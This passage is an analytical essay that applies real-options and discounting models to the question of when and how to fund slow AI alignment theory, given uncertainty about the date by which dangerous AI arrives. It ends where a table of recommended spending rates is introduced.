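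Volatile demand, by contrast, makes the firm invest later, because the firm can learn about demand by waiting. It cannot learn how long construction will take until it starts building. Jeon and Nishihara's benchmark inputs are a discount rate of 8 percent, growth of 2 percent and volatility of 20 percent. With these and an average delay of ten years, their formulas imply that, compared with a fixed delay, an exponentially distributed one lowers the investment threshold by about 12 percent and raises the option's value by about 30 percent.

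Jeon and Nishihara's model has no deadline, but their result can be extended to one because e^(−λτ) has the same form as their discount factor, with λ in place of ρ − α. The extension assumes that the time a theory takes is independent of when the deadline arrives. This could easily be false, for example if better AI tools speed up both theory and the development of dangerous systems. Jeon and Nishihara make a similar independence assumption to keep the mathematics manageable, and they call for tests of whether their results hold without it.

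They also show how to convert an uncertain delay into its certainty equivalent, the fixed delay with the same value, which is always shorter than the average. An earlier version by Jeon and Nishihara (2024), under the same title, gives the formula for the exponential case. With λ in place of ρ − α, it becomes

ln(1 + λ*m*)/λ.

With a median deadline of five years and an average lag of ten years, the certainty equivalent is 6.3 years, and 8.6 years for the four-stage theory.

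### Which kinds of uncertainty help

The result compares lags with the same average. People often become less sure how long a project will take because they realise it could overrun, which also raises the average. Jeon and Nishihara mention the Finnish nuclear reactor Olkiluoto 3, which was due in 2009 and finished in 2022. A funder who learns that theory projects tend to overrun should value them less.

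Even with the same average, more variance is not always better, because the benefit comes from a real chance of finishing early. Suppose that a theory takes 9 years with probability 0.99 and 109 years with probability 0.01. The average is 10 years, and the variance is about four times that of the four-stage theory. But with a five-year median deadline, its probability of finishing in time is 0.28, compared with 0.30 for the four-stage theory. Almost all of its variance comes from a delay so long that the result would be useless.

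The exponential pattern therefore favors slow theory, because it makes completion more likely in the first year than in any later year. Jeon and Nishihara cite data on factories, housing and commercial buildings in which the most common delay is noticeably above zero and some projects take much longer. A theory that builds on several intermediate results is probably closer to the four-stage case.

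The exponential assumption matters even more if the funder pays as the work proceeds. With a cost of 0.1 per year and an average lag of ten years, each year of work has a one-in-ten chance of finishing the research, worth 0.1 × 2.4 = 0.24. The research would then be worth its cost however close the deadline was. A programme that cannot produce anything in its first years would not be worth its cost if the deadline fell within them.

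The advantage of an uncertain lag also applies only at the start. Jeon notes that the time remaining on a fixed delay shrinks as time passes, while the expected time remaining on an exponential one stays the same. If five years pass without the deadline arriving, the fixed ten-year theory has five years left and is in time with probability 0.5. The exponential theory still has ten years left on average and is in time with probability 0.42, as before. A funder who rightly preferred the exponential theory at the start would now prefer the fixed one.

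People often dislike uncertain dates, even though they should like them under the standard economic model. In *Time Lotteries*, DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2018) offered 197 people choices between dates for receiving the same prize. One choice was between $15 in two weeks and a gamble with the same average delay, a 75 percent chance of getting the $15 in one week and a 25 percent chance of getting it in five. The certain date was chosen by 66 percent of people in the version with longer delays and 56 percent in the version with shorter delays. Very few people took the more uncertain date every time.

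The published version, *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience* (2020), proves that in a very broad class of models, anyone who ever prefers the certain date must also violate a form of impatience that applies to risky choices. That person will sometimes prefer a coin toss between a small prize soon and a large prize later to one between a large prize soon and a small prize later.

A dislike of uncertain dates matters less when there is a deadline. If all that matters is whether the theory is ready in time, there are only two outcomes, so the funder should prefer the higher probability of success, whatever their attitude to risk.

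### Choosing lines of theory

When the deadline is close, most of the value of a portfolio of theory comes from lines that might finish unusually fast. Suppose a funder divides its money equally between theories that take exactly ten years and theories with an exponential lag averaging ten years. All have the same cost, chance of success and value if they succeed in time. With a median deadline of 20 years, the exponential theories provide 51 percent of the portfolio's value before the premium. Their share rises to 63 percent for a median of five years and 81 percent for 2.5 years. If four-stage theories replace the exponential ones, their share at 2.5 years is 66 percent.

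The expected length of a project is therefore a poor guide to its value. If the median time to the deadline is five years, a theory whose completion time is exponentially distributed with a mean of 20 years is slightly more likely to be ready in time than one that takes exactly ten years. A theory with a one-in-three chance of being ready in two years, and no chance after that, is also slightly more likely to be in time than the ten-year theory. A funder would learn more by asking researchers how likely they are to have a usable result within two or three years than by asking how long the work will take.

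Fast lines may also be less likely to succeed, perhaps because their approach is more speculative. The closer the deadline, the more of the success probability is worth giving up for speed. With a five-year median, a two-year theory is about three times as likely to be in time as a ten-year theory, so it is the better choice even if it is only slightly more than a third as likely to succeed. With a 2.5-year median, it needs to be only slightly more than a ninth as likely to succeed, and with a 20-year median, at least three-quarters as likely. These ratios assume that both theories would be equally useful, which is doubtful if the faster one solves an easier version of the problem.

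Money can sometimes speed up a slow line of research, for example by paying for more researchers. Cutting a fixed ten-year lag to nine years adds 0.06 to the option's value when the median deadline is 20 years away, 0.09 when it is five years away and 0.05 when it is 2.5 years away. Speeding up slow theory is most valuable at intermediate deadlines because the theory will probably arrive in time anyway if the deadline is distant, and saving one year out of ten will rarely be enough if it is very close.

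## Does uncertainty about the deadline raise or lower the value?

The calculations with a deadline have so far assumed that the funder knows the hazard rate. In practice, forecasters disagree widely about AI timelines, so the funder is unsure how close the deadline is. Uncertainty about the expiry date can raise or lower an option's value. According to Gryglewicz and colleagues (2008), the real-options literature generally predicts that more uncertainty raises the value of waiting, but that prediction concerns uncertainty about what a project is worth, so it doesn't show that an uncertain deadline favors slow theory.

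### Spread around the same median

The ten-year theory from the worked example is worthless if the deadline is certain to arrive in year 5. If the deadline instead has a constant hazard rate with a median of five years, the theory has a 0.25 chance of being finished in time, so all of its value comes from the uncertainty. When the deadline is around year 20, uncertainty lowers the theory's value. The theory is certain to be finished in time if the date is fixed, but has only a 0.71 chance under a constant hazard rate with the same median.

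Volatility in a project's value helps an option holder because the holder sees that value before paying the exercise cost, but the holder must pay the premium before knowing the deadline. A theory that takes ten years to develop pays off nothing if the deadline falls by year 10, and the same amount whether it falls in year 15 or year 50. The payoff is therefore a step function of the deadline. A step function is neither convex nor concave, so Jensen's inequality does not determine whether uncertainty raises or lowers the average payoff.

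The earlier finding that slow theory benefits from an uncertain lag has the same limit, because it depended on a constant hazard rate. If the deadline were fixed at year 12, a theory that takes exactly ten years would always be in time, while one with an exponentially distributed lag averaging ten years would be in time with probability 0.70.

A constant hazard rate allows only one amount of spread for each median. In a lognormal distribution, where the logarithm of the deadline follows a bell curve, the spread can change while the median stays put. Let *f* be the factor such that the deadline has about a two-thirds chance of falling between the median divided by *f* and the median multiplied by *f*. With median *M*, a theory with lag τ is then in time with probability

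Φ(ln(*M*/τ) / ln *f*),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. The table gives this probability for the ten-year theory, with the net value in brackets.

| Spread factor *f* | Median of 5 years | Median of 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| No spread | 0 (−1.00) | 1.00 (+1.40) |
| 1.5 | 0.04 (−0.90) | 0.96 (+1.30) |
| 2 | 0.16 (−0.62) | 0.84 (+1.02) |
| 4 | 0.31 (−0.26) | 0.69 (+0.66) |
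| 8 | 0.37 (−0.11) | 0.63 (+0.51) |

A wider spread of possible deadlines raises the value when the median deadline falls before the theory matures and lowers it when the median falls after. In both columns, the probability that the theory matures before the deadline moves towards one half as the spread grows. For a median of exactly ten years, that probability is one half whatever the spread.

The theory breaks even when its probability of arriving in time is 1/2.4, or about 0.42. With a five-year median, reaching that probability would require a spread factor of about 27, which amounts to knowing almost nothing about the deadline. A theory worth twice as much for the same premium would need a factor of only about 2.3. Uncertainty can therefore justify a slow theory that looks too late, but only if the theory would be worth much more than its premium if it arrived in time.

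### When forecasters disagree

Suppose a funder trusts two forecasters equally. Both expect a constant hazard rate, but one expects a median of 2.5 years and the other a median of 20 years. The ten-year theory has a 0.06 chance of being in time if the short forecast is right and a 0.71 chance if the long one is. The funder's own distribution is an equally weighted average of the two forecasts, called a mixture, which gives the theory a 0.38 chance.

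Several shortcuts give different answers, and one of them changes the decision.

| Method | Probability of being in time | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two medians (11.25 years) | 0.54 | +0.30 |
| Average the two probabilities (the mixture) | 0.38 | −0.08 |
| Use one hazard rate with the mixture's median (about 6 years) | 0.32 | −0.24 |
| Average the two hazard rates (a median of 4.4 years) | 0.21 | −0.50 |

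Only the mixture is correct if the funder believes one of the two forecasters is right but does not know which. Averaging the medians would lead the funder to pay for a theory that loses money on average. Using a single hazard rate with the right median would undervalue the theory, because it understates the chance of a very late deadline.

The theory's prospects depend almost entirely on the long forecast, which accounts for 92 percent of the 0.38. Even if the funder gave that forecast a weight of only 20 percent, it would still account for 74 percent of a smaller total. The funder would have to give it a weight of 55 percent to break even.

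Disagreement about the deadline makes fast work slightly less valuable. A theory that takes two years arrives in time with probability 0.75 under the mixture, compared with 0.79 under the single hazard rate with the same median. The effect reverses here because two years is less than the median of six.

### Weitzman's result on uncertain discount rates

Economists met the same problem when they tried to value projects whose benefits arrive centuries later. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, considers several scenarios for the future interest rate. In the simplest version, scenario *j* has probability *p*ⱼ and a constant rate *r*ⱼ, so a dollar at time *t* is worth e^(−*r*ⱼ*t*) today in that scenario. An investor who has to choose before knowing the scenario should value the dollar at the average of these discount factors,

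*A*(*t*) = Σ *p*ⱼe^(−*r*ⱼ*t*).

The rate at which this average shrinks is the discount rate that the investor should apply at time *t*. It works out as

*R*(*t*) = Σ *w*ⱼ*r*ⱼ, with *w*ⱼ = *p*ⱼe^(−*r*ⱼ*t*) / *A*(*t*).

At *t* = 0, the weights *w*ⱼ equal the probabilities. As *t* grows, compound discounting removes almost all of the value in the scenarios with high rates, so the weight shifts to the scenario with the lowest rate, and *R*(*t*) falls steadily towards that rate. This result is the basis for the declining rates in the fusion study. *Declining Discount Rates* (Cropper, Freeman and colleagues, 2014) reports that the UK and France have adopted declining schedules.

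A hazard rate acts like a discount rate, so the proof also holds if the scenarios stand for forecasters and *r*ⱼ for their hazard rates. *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) studies the hazard-rate version for rewards that may never be realised. People in experiments discount as though the hazard fell with longer delays, and uncertainty about the true hazard rate can produce that pattern.

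For the two forecasters, the effective hazard rate starts at 15.6 percent a year and falls toward 3.5 percent. Extra delay therefore reduces a slow theory's chance of being in time by less than a single forecast would suggest. Stretching a theory from 20 years to 30 removes 30 percent of that chance under the mixture, but 68 percent under the single hazard rate with the same median. The low later rate does not make up for the high early risk, as Weitzman also stresses for discounting, so the 20-year theory has only a 0.25 chance of being in time under the mixture.

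The result depends on the uncertainty lasting. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000), a working paper, derives lower rates for the distant future when future rates are both uncertain and highly correlated over time, and it measures the effect using two centuries of US interest rates. If the hazard rate switched at random between the two forecasts every year, the ten-year theory would have a 0.23 probability of being in time, instead of 0.38, because hardly any ten-year period would consist only of low-hazard years. Disagreement about how hard it is to build dangerous AI is lasting in this sense, because one side is wrong, but swings in investment or regulation may not be.

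An alignment solution, unlike Weitzman's dollar, may also be worth more in some scenarios than in others. A late deadline gives other people more time to make cheaper methods work. If that halved the chance of needing the theory under the long forecast, the forecast would still supply 85 percent of the option's value, but the total would fall by almost half. If nobody ever builds dangerous AI, there is no deadline and no need for a solution.

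### How the weights move as years pass

A funder who assumes a single constant hazard rate learns nothing from the fact that the deadline has not arrived. If the funder instead uses a mixture of a short and a long forecast, each year without the deadline is evidence for the long one, because such a year was less likely under the short one. The updated weights are the same *w*ⱼ as in Weitzman's formula.

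| Years without the deadline | Weight on the long forecast | Effective hazard rate per year | Median time remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 15.6% | 6.0 years |
| 5 | 77% | 9.0% | 12.9 years |
| 10 | 92% | 5.4% | 17.6 years |
| 20 | 99% | 3.7% | 19.8 years |

After five years, the median time remaining has more than doubled. Someone who says the deadline is six years away, and five years later says it is thirteen years away, may look unreliable but could be updating correctly on the evidence. The table accounts only for the fact that the deadline has not arrived. Rapid progress in AI during those five years could shift weight back to the short forecast.

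This learning helps a programme funded in stages, such as the ten-year theory split into two five-year stages. If the deadline has not arrived after the first stage, the second has a 0.71 chance of finishing in time, compared with 0.56 under the single hazard rate. The staged programme is worth +0.44, while the same research paid for in advance is worth −0.08. Most of that gain comes from dropping unpromising research, as in the earlier version without a deadline.

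### The case for working on early scenarios

Weitzman concludes that people planning very long-term projects should favor the policy that would be best if interest rates turned out to be low. By analogy, a funder of alignment theory might plan mainly for long timelines. The 92 percent figure is not enough to justify this, because it only shows when a ten-year theory is useful, and the same money might do more good if spent on faster work.

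When we account for both forecasts, a two-year theory is a better choice than the ten-year one if it is at least 51 percent as likely to succeed. Under the single hazard rate with the same median, the threshold is 40 percent. Disagreement between the forecasts therefore slightly favours slow work, as long as a solution is worth the same whenever the deadline comes.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that extra work is worth more when the deadline is early. If AI comes late, many people will have had decades to work on its safety, with more money and probably more public attention. If it comes soon, only people working now can help. Each additional year of work on a problem tends to achieve less than the last, so a year of work adds more if AI comes soon, when less will have been done in total.

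His first calculation compares work on AI that arrives within 20 years of 2015 with work on AI that arrives in the 50 years after that. When people have little idea how hard a problem is, he argues, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total resources devoted to it. One more unit of work then adds a chance proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is the total that the problem will have received by the time a solution is needed. The value of a unit of early-scenario work, relative to late-scenario work, is the product of these ratios:

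- how likely early AI is compared with late AI, with a median estimate of 0.22
- how relevant today's work is to the early problem compared with the late one, with a median of 1.5
- how many times as much work the late problem will receive in total, with a median of 10.

The estimates came from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Multiplying their median estimates gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work on early scenarios is about three times as valuable.

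That calculation assumes that work done now does not lead to more work later. Cotton-Barratt also tries the opposite extreme, in which each field grows exponentially from the work already done. If a funder raises the total work on a problem by 1 percent, it stays 1 percent higher from then on. With logarithmic returns, this adds the same chance of success whenever the deadline comes, so the growth of the field no longer favours early scenarios. The comparison now depends on how much work each problem has received so far, because adding 1 percent to a smaller total takes less work. The researchers' median estimate was that the late problem had received three times as much work, so the value of early work relative to late work becomes 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. Under this assumption, work on late scenarios is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early ones.

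Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between these extremes. He concludes that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, and that the models give weak support for paying more attention to early scenarios. The input estimates vary too widely to support a stronger conclusion. Combining everyone's lowest or highest estimates in the first calculation gives results from 0.12 to 153. He acknowledges that the result also depends on the assumption of logarithmic returns. If the chance of success rose with the square root of resources instead, the factor of 10 would shrink to about 3.2 and the two kinds of work would be almost equally valuable.

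The probability estimate is probably the most out of date. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt wrote that almost everyone thought late arrival much more likely, but the philosopher Toby Ord recently told Robert Wiblin in an interview that his median date for the arrival of AI that would mark the deadline for alignment is 2038. If early and late arrival were equally likely and nothing else had changed, both calculations would favour early scenarios, by factors of 15 and 3. But other inputs must have changed too, since early scenarios now get much more attention than they did.

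Even a strong preference for early scenarios would raise the value of slow theory much less than that of fast theory. Suppose that a solution is worth ten times as much under the short forecast because hardly anyone else would have found one. The ten-year theory would still get slightly more than half of its value from the long forecast, while the two-year theory would get 86 percent of its value from the short one. To be worth as much as the ten-year theory, the two-year theory would need to be only a fifth as likely to succeed, rather than half as likely.

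Cotton-Barratt's suggestions for early scenarios are mostly practical. In the discussion of his announcement, *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, he mentions studying the designs most likely to lead to AI, working on containment and collecting data on human values. For late scenarios, he thinks the main benefit of work today is attracting more people to the problem. His direct-value calculation doesn't include this benefit, which could be a reason to fund slow theory if the theory draws in researchers who later do faster work.

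He also argues that people may neglect early scenarios because someone who spends twenty years preparing for an unlikely early arrival will probably look foolish afterwards, even if the bet was sensible. He suggests separate efforts for different scenarios rather than one strategy for all of them. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) similarly recommends planning for a wide range of dates, which includes hedging immediately against early arrival and preparing for a late one.

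### Leverage in 2027, 2035 and 2045

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, challenges the view that effort matters most if AI comes soon. It compares scenarios in which AI systems fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. MacAskill and Taylor define leverage as the expected impact of a strategy if a given scenario occurs, regardless of how likely that scenario is.

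For work against an AI takeover, which includes most alignment theory, leverage is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of the future if no takeover happens. Earlier arguments mostly considered the risk reduction. MacAskill and Taylor estimate the value of a future without a takeover by multiplying the chances of avoiding several further failures, such as a handful of people seizing control of the world's resources, or societies locking in their values too early. Their estimates are on a scale where 1 means a near-best future is certain.

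| Value of the future without a takeover | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor's estimate | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill's estimate | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

The 2027 scenario scores lower than 2035 mainly because rapid change makes extreme concentration of power more likely. The 2045 scenario also scores lower than 2035, mainly because authoritarian governments, particularly China's, are likely to have more influence by then. Preventing a takeover is worth 29 percent more in 2035 than in 2027 on Taylor's figures, and 54 percent more on MacAskill's. Concentrating on 2027 therefore makes sense only if it would reduce the risk by at least that much more.

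Taylor's figure for 2045 appears to contain an error, because the probabilities listed for it multiply to 0.16. With that correction, the 2035 scenario is worth 75 percent more than the 2045 scenario, instead of the reported 93 percent, and the ranking of the three scenarios does not change. A larger reason for caution is that MacAskill and Taylor say they could easily have ranked 2027 highest on another day or with a slightly different model. They consider the method more important than the numbers.

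MacAskill and Taylor give researchers and funders different advice. Experienced researchers who can start immediately should probably focus on short timelines, where skilled people are scarcer than money and each can reduce the risk more. They advise funders to focus on timelines closer to 2035, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a year or two. A longer period gives new organisations time to grow and may let funders pay for large amounts of work by AI systems. For work that improves the future in ways other than preventing an AI takeover, they tentatively favour long timelines such as 2045. That work matters only if humanity avoids a takeover, which they think is more likely if AI comes later.

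One of their main arguments for longer timelines is that resources will grow. They cite annual growth of 10 to 25 percent in the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and many of the people for this work. At that rate, resources would be two to six times larger in 2035 than in 2027. Cotton-Barratt uses the same growth as an argument for early scenarios, since it means more competition for each useful project. The two arguments can both be right. With logarithmic returns, as in Cotton-Barratt's growth calculation, a funder whose money grows as fast as the whole field keeps the same share of the total and therefore the same impact. Growth therefore favours longer timelines for a funder only if its own resources grow faster than everyone else's.

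The advice to funders fits a large foundation better than a small funder of theory. Someone who pays a few theorists already at work doesn't have to find a use for billions of dollars, and so faces nearly the same choice as the researchers. A focus on 2035 also does not amount to support for ten-year theory. A theory that starts in late 2026 and takes ten years will be ready in late 2036, about a year after the latest date in that scenario. It could still be in time if the deadline comes somewhat later than the point when AI research is automated. Otherwise it would be in time only in worlds closer to the 2045 scenario, where both MacAskill and Taylor put the lowest value on preventing a takeover.

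## Is it better to fund theory now or to wait?

A line of theory can be worth its premium and still be worth postponing. The net values so far are for paying today rather than never paying, but a funder can also keep the money for a year and then decide. Although waiting makes the theory less likely to be ready in time, the funder may learn during that year that nobody needs it and save the premium.

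### What a year's delay costs

If a funder waits *d* years before starting a theory with lag τ, the theory is in time with probability e^(−λ(τ + *d*)), where λ is the hazard rate. At the start of the wait, this probability falls at a yearly rate of

λe^(−λτ).

A short delay changes the outcome only if the deadline arrives just after an immediate start would have produced the theory. The factor e^(−λτ) is the chance that the deadline has not arrived by then, and λ is the chance per year that it arrives at that point. Delay, like speeding up slow theory, therefore matters most at intermediate deadlines, and the loss from it is largest when λ = 1/τ. The median deadline is then 0.69 times the lag, or about seven years for a theory that takes ten years to produce.

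The table shows how many percentage points a one-year delay takes off the probability of being in time.

| Median deadline | Two-year theory | Ten-year theory | Twenty-year theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 5 years | 9.8 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 2.5 years | 13.9 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

Shorter timelines therefore make fast theory more urgent, but beyond a certain point they make slow theory less urgent.

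The cost of delay and the value of the option are different quantities. A year's delay costs the ten-year theory more with a five-year median than with a 20-year one, yet in the worked example, paying a premium in advance for the theory is worthwhile only with the 20-year median. A funder may therefore be right to refuse a programme that researchers call urgent, even if the researchers are right about the cost of delay.

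Disagreement about timelines makes slow theory less urgent. For the funder who gave equal weight to medians of 2.5 and 20 years, a year's delay lowers the chance that the ten-year theory is finished in time by 2.0 percentage points, the average of the two figures in the table. With a single hazard rate and the same overall median of six years, the drop would be 3.4 points.

### What waiting can save

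Let *g* be the option's value after allowing for the deadline, *P* the premium and *p* the probability that the theory is needed. Funding it now is worth *g* − *P*. Suppose instead that the funder waits *d* years, knows by then whether the theory is needed, and pays only if it is. Waiting is then worth

e^(−λ*d*) × (*g* − *pP*),

provided that a theory known to be needed is worth its premium. The funder avoids the premium whenever the theory turns out to be unnecessary, but loses the whole opportunity if the deadline arrives during the wait.

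The next table applies this to the ten-year theory, with a premium of 1 and a 0.3 chance that the theory is needed. It also shows a case where the option is worth ten times as much. As before, the numbers are invented and there is no ordinary discounting.

| Option value without a deadline | Median deadline | Fund now | Wait one year for the answer | Wait three years for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
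| 2.4 | 20 years | +0.70 | +1.35 | +1.26 |
| 2.4 | 5 years | −0.40 | +0.26 | +0.20 |
| 24 | 20 years | +15.97 | +16.10 | +15.02 |
| 24 | 5 years | +5.00 | +4.96 | +3.76 |

When the option is worth only 2.4, the premium uses up much of its value, so it is important to avoid paying it unnecessarily. With a 20-year median, the funder should be willing to wait about 20 years for a definite answer. With a five-year median, the theory is not worth funding today but would be if the funder learned that it was needed.

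If the option is worth 24, the longest worthwhile wait falls to about 1.2 years with the 20-year median and just under a year with the five-year median. People who favour alignment theory often believe a solution would be worth vastly more than the research costs. If they are right, the chance of saving the research budget is a poor reason to wait.

The table also overstates the value of waiting, because it assumes the evidence will be conclusive. The best evidence on whether cheaper methods fail will probably come from the most capable systems, and once those exist, there may be little time left for a ten-year programme.

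### The investment rule with a closing window

Evidence usually arrives gradually. The standard model for that case is McDonald and Siegel's, in which the option holder waits until the project is worth β/(β − 1) times its cost. With a discount rate of 4 percent, no drift and volatility of 20 percent, that ratio is 2.0.

The basic real-options rule assumes that the opportunity will still exist after the wait. Firms can often rely on this. *Wait-and-see* (Stokey, 2016) models a firm that stops investing while a change in tax policy is uncertain, then carries out the postponed projects once the uncertainty is over. A funder of alignment theory who waits may lose the opportunity.

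As in the earlier calculation for a finished theory, the deadline adds λ to the discount rate. The equation for β becomes

½σ²β(β − 1) + αβ − (ρ + λ) = 0.

A median deadline of five years means λ = 0.139. With the same inputs as before, β(β − 1) = 2 × 0.179/0.04 = 8.9, so β is about 3.5 and the required ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.4. For a project whose value equals its cost, the right to invest later is worth 12 percent of that cost, down from 25 percent.

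The hazard rate also lowers the value of the theory, because the deadline may arrive while the research is under way. The table separates the two effects by comparing the ratio the rule requires with the actual ratio of value to premium for two theories. Both theories would be worth 2.4 if they were ready immediately, and their values include ordinary discounting at 4 percent.

| Median deadline | Required ratio | Actual ratio, two-year theory | Actual ratio, ten-year theory |
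|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 20 years | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 years | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 years | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

The two-year theory passes the test at every median except 2.5 years, where it narrowly fails. The ten-year theory never passes. A closer deadline makes the test easier to pass, but it reduces the value of slow theory much faster.

A deadline can still make funding now better than waiting. If a theory is worth 1.5 times its premium after allowing for its lag and any deadline, the funder should pay now when the median deadline is five years away, but wait when there is no deadline.

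### When a long lag favours an early start

Greater uncertainty normally gives an investor more reason to wait. In *Investment Lags* (1996), Bar-Ilan and Strange found that it can have the opposite effect when a project takes a long time to complete. In *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (2000), Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello found a similar result for an electricity company deciding when to start building new power plants. The company loses money on idle capacity and loses more during a shortage, while demand grows by an average of 350 megawatts a year but fluctuates around that trend.

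When a power plant takes one year to build, an increase in the standard deviation of demand from 10 to 450 megawatts leads the company to start its next plant about a year later. When a plant takes eight years, the same increase in uncertainty leads the company to start slightly earlier.

A company that can build plants quickly can respond to a surge in demand, so it worries mainly about having plants that nobody needs. If building takes a long time, the company can also run short for years. More uncertainty increases both risks, but the risk of unneeded plants is a reason to start later, while the risk of a shortage is a reason to start sooner.

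Which risk matters more depends on what a shortage costs. If the company does not discount the future, uncertainty stops affecting its plans once the lag is long enough. The threshold is 0.8 years when a unit of shortage costs 2.5 times as much as a unit of idle capacity, and 7.2 years when it costs a tenth as much.

Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, modified Bar-Ilan and Strange's model so that he could solve it exactly. With a short lag, uncertainty always discourages investment, but with a long enough lag, the effect reverses as uncertainty grows. According to an earlier version, *Lags, Convexity and the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, the profit level that triggers investment first rises with uncertainty and then falls, so moderate uncertainty delays a long project and greater uncertainty can hasten it. Uncertainty encourages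 investment over a wider range when the lag is longer or profits are more convex, meaning that good market conditions add more to profit than equally bad ones remove. Welling, Lukas and Kupfer, in *The investment-uncertainty relationship*, argue that such reversals are the rule when investment is measured by the probability of investing within a given time.

For alignment theory, the equivalent of an idle power plant is a finished theory that nobody needs, and the equivalent of a power shortage is needing a theory before one is ready. The shortage is probably far worse, which favours starting slow work early. However, an electricity company can still sell power from a plant it finishes late, whereas a theory that misses its deadline may be useless. The argument for starting early therefore applies only while the theory has a reasonable chance of being ready in time.

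### What only the research can reveal

Waiting is useful only if relevant information arrives in the meantime. In *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, Pindyck (1992; published version 1993) studies projects that take time to complete and whose cost is uncertain. He distinguishes technical uncertainty from uncertainty about input costs. Technical uncertainty is about how much time, effort and material a project will take, and investors resolve it only by carrying out the project. Input costs, such as wages and the price of materials, change whether or not anyone invests.

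In Pindyck's example of technical uncertainty, a project needs a first phase costing $1 and has a 50% chance of needing a second costing $4. Waiting would not reveal whether the second phase is needed. The finished project is worth $2.80 and its expected cost is $3, so a simple calculation gives a loss of $0.20. But the firm can stop after the first phase if the project needs the second, so starting is worth 0.5 × $2.80 − $1 = $0.40.

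In his example of input-cost uncertainty, it is instead better to wait. A project costs $3 today and will cost either $2 or $4 next year, with equal probability. The finished project is worth $3.20. Ignoring interest, investing now earns $0.20, while waiting and investing only if the cost falls earns 0.5 × (3.20 − 2) = $0.60 on average.

Pindyck proves that the difference between these examples holds generally. Both kinds of uncertainty make the opportunity more valuable, but technical uncertainty raises the highest expected cost at which a firm should go ahead, while input-cost uncertainty lowers it.

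The table sorts the main questions about alignment theory in a similar way.

| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Do cheaper methods work on more capable systems? | Waiting, while other people build and test those systems |
| How close is the deadline? | Mostly waiting |
| Will developers or governments pay to apply a new method? | Mostly waiting |
| Can anyone prove the theorem, or define the property it is about? | Only the research |
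| How long will the remaining steps take? | Mostly the research |
| Do the theory's assumptions fit real systems? | Both, because someone needs a precise theory and a system to compare it with |

A funder who is mainly unsure whether anyone will need the theory has a reason to wait. If the main doubt is whether the idea works, waiting will not help, and the funder should either pay for a first stage or drop it. Pindyck notes that engineering studies can reduce some cost uncertainty before construction starts. A few months' work on a simplified version of a theoretical problem could do the same.

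Paying in stages lets a funder learn in both ways at once. Suppose the ten-year theory is split into two five-year stages costing 0.4 and 0.6, the median deadline is 20 years, and everyone will know in five years whether the theory is needed. If the funder had to pay the whole premium in advance, starting today would be worth 0.70 and waiting for the answer 1.17. With staged payment, starting today is worth 1.26 and waiting 1.29, which removes almost all the advantage of waiting. The funder risks only 0.4 before getting the answer, and the researchers complete the first stage in the meantime. If a solution's value net of development cost were ten times higher, starting today would be clearly better, at 16.5 against 14.1.

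### Ord's case for postponing direct research

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord considered how timing affects the value of work to reduce the risk of human extinction and similar disasters. His main reason for delay is that people see distant threats less clearly, which he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years on AI safety may find that another risk was larger, that the work addressed the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have done it anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done early could have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

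Other work is more valuable early on. Ord gives these reasons:

- **Course setting** means finding out which direction to take. People who correct a mistake sooner waste less effort on it.
- **Self-improvement**, such as training, pays off for longer if people do it sooner.
- **Growth** increases the labour available later. Ord thought that an hour spent attracting people to the field could produce a hundred hours of later work.
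- **Serial depth** refers to work whose stages must happen in order. Adding people at the end cannot fully replace years of earlier work.

Theory is slow because of its serial depth, the factor Ord was least certain about. He noted that examples from business seemed to involve only a couple of years. He recommended spending the following decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, with more research on specific risks in later decades. He made an exception for early research that helps people choose a direction or gives the field academic credibility.

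This advice depended on the timelines of 2014. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers, and so expected 25 to 35 years before most of the risk. Suppose a clearer view of the problem makes research ten times as valuable after 25 years. Assuming a constant hazard rate, waiting is then worth the risk of missing the deadline only if the median deadline is more than 7.5 years away. The decade he set aside for preparation has also passed, so under his own schedule, more effort should now go to direct research.

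### How fast to spend a fixed fund

Unlike labour, money can be invested and used to buy more research later. In a simple model of this choice, donors decide once a decade how much of their capital to spend on safety. They don't know when advanced AI will arrive or how much research will be enough. If AI arrives before they have done enough, everyone dies. Otherwise, they can enjoy whatever money is left. With a median arrival date of about 2050, taken from surveys at the time, the best spending rate peaks at 3 percent of capital a year. With a median ten years away, the best rate is 5 percent a year in the first decade. With a median 100 years away, the donors should spend nothing for 50 years.

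*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses a more detailed model and recommends faster spending. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human-level abilities. In the model, a single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk and divides it between research and influence over AI developers. Both have diminishing returns, and competition makes influence more expensive over time. As preparation improves, the probability of success rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again.

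Cook and Corlouer conclude that funders should spend at least 5 percent of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35 percent, compared with an actual rate of at most 3 percent. The table gives the approximate rates they recommend for 2022 to 2030, as a percentage of capital per year.

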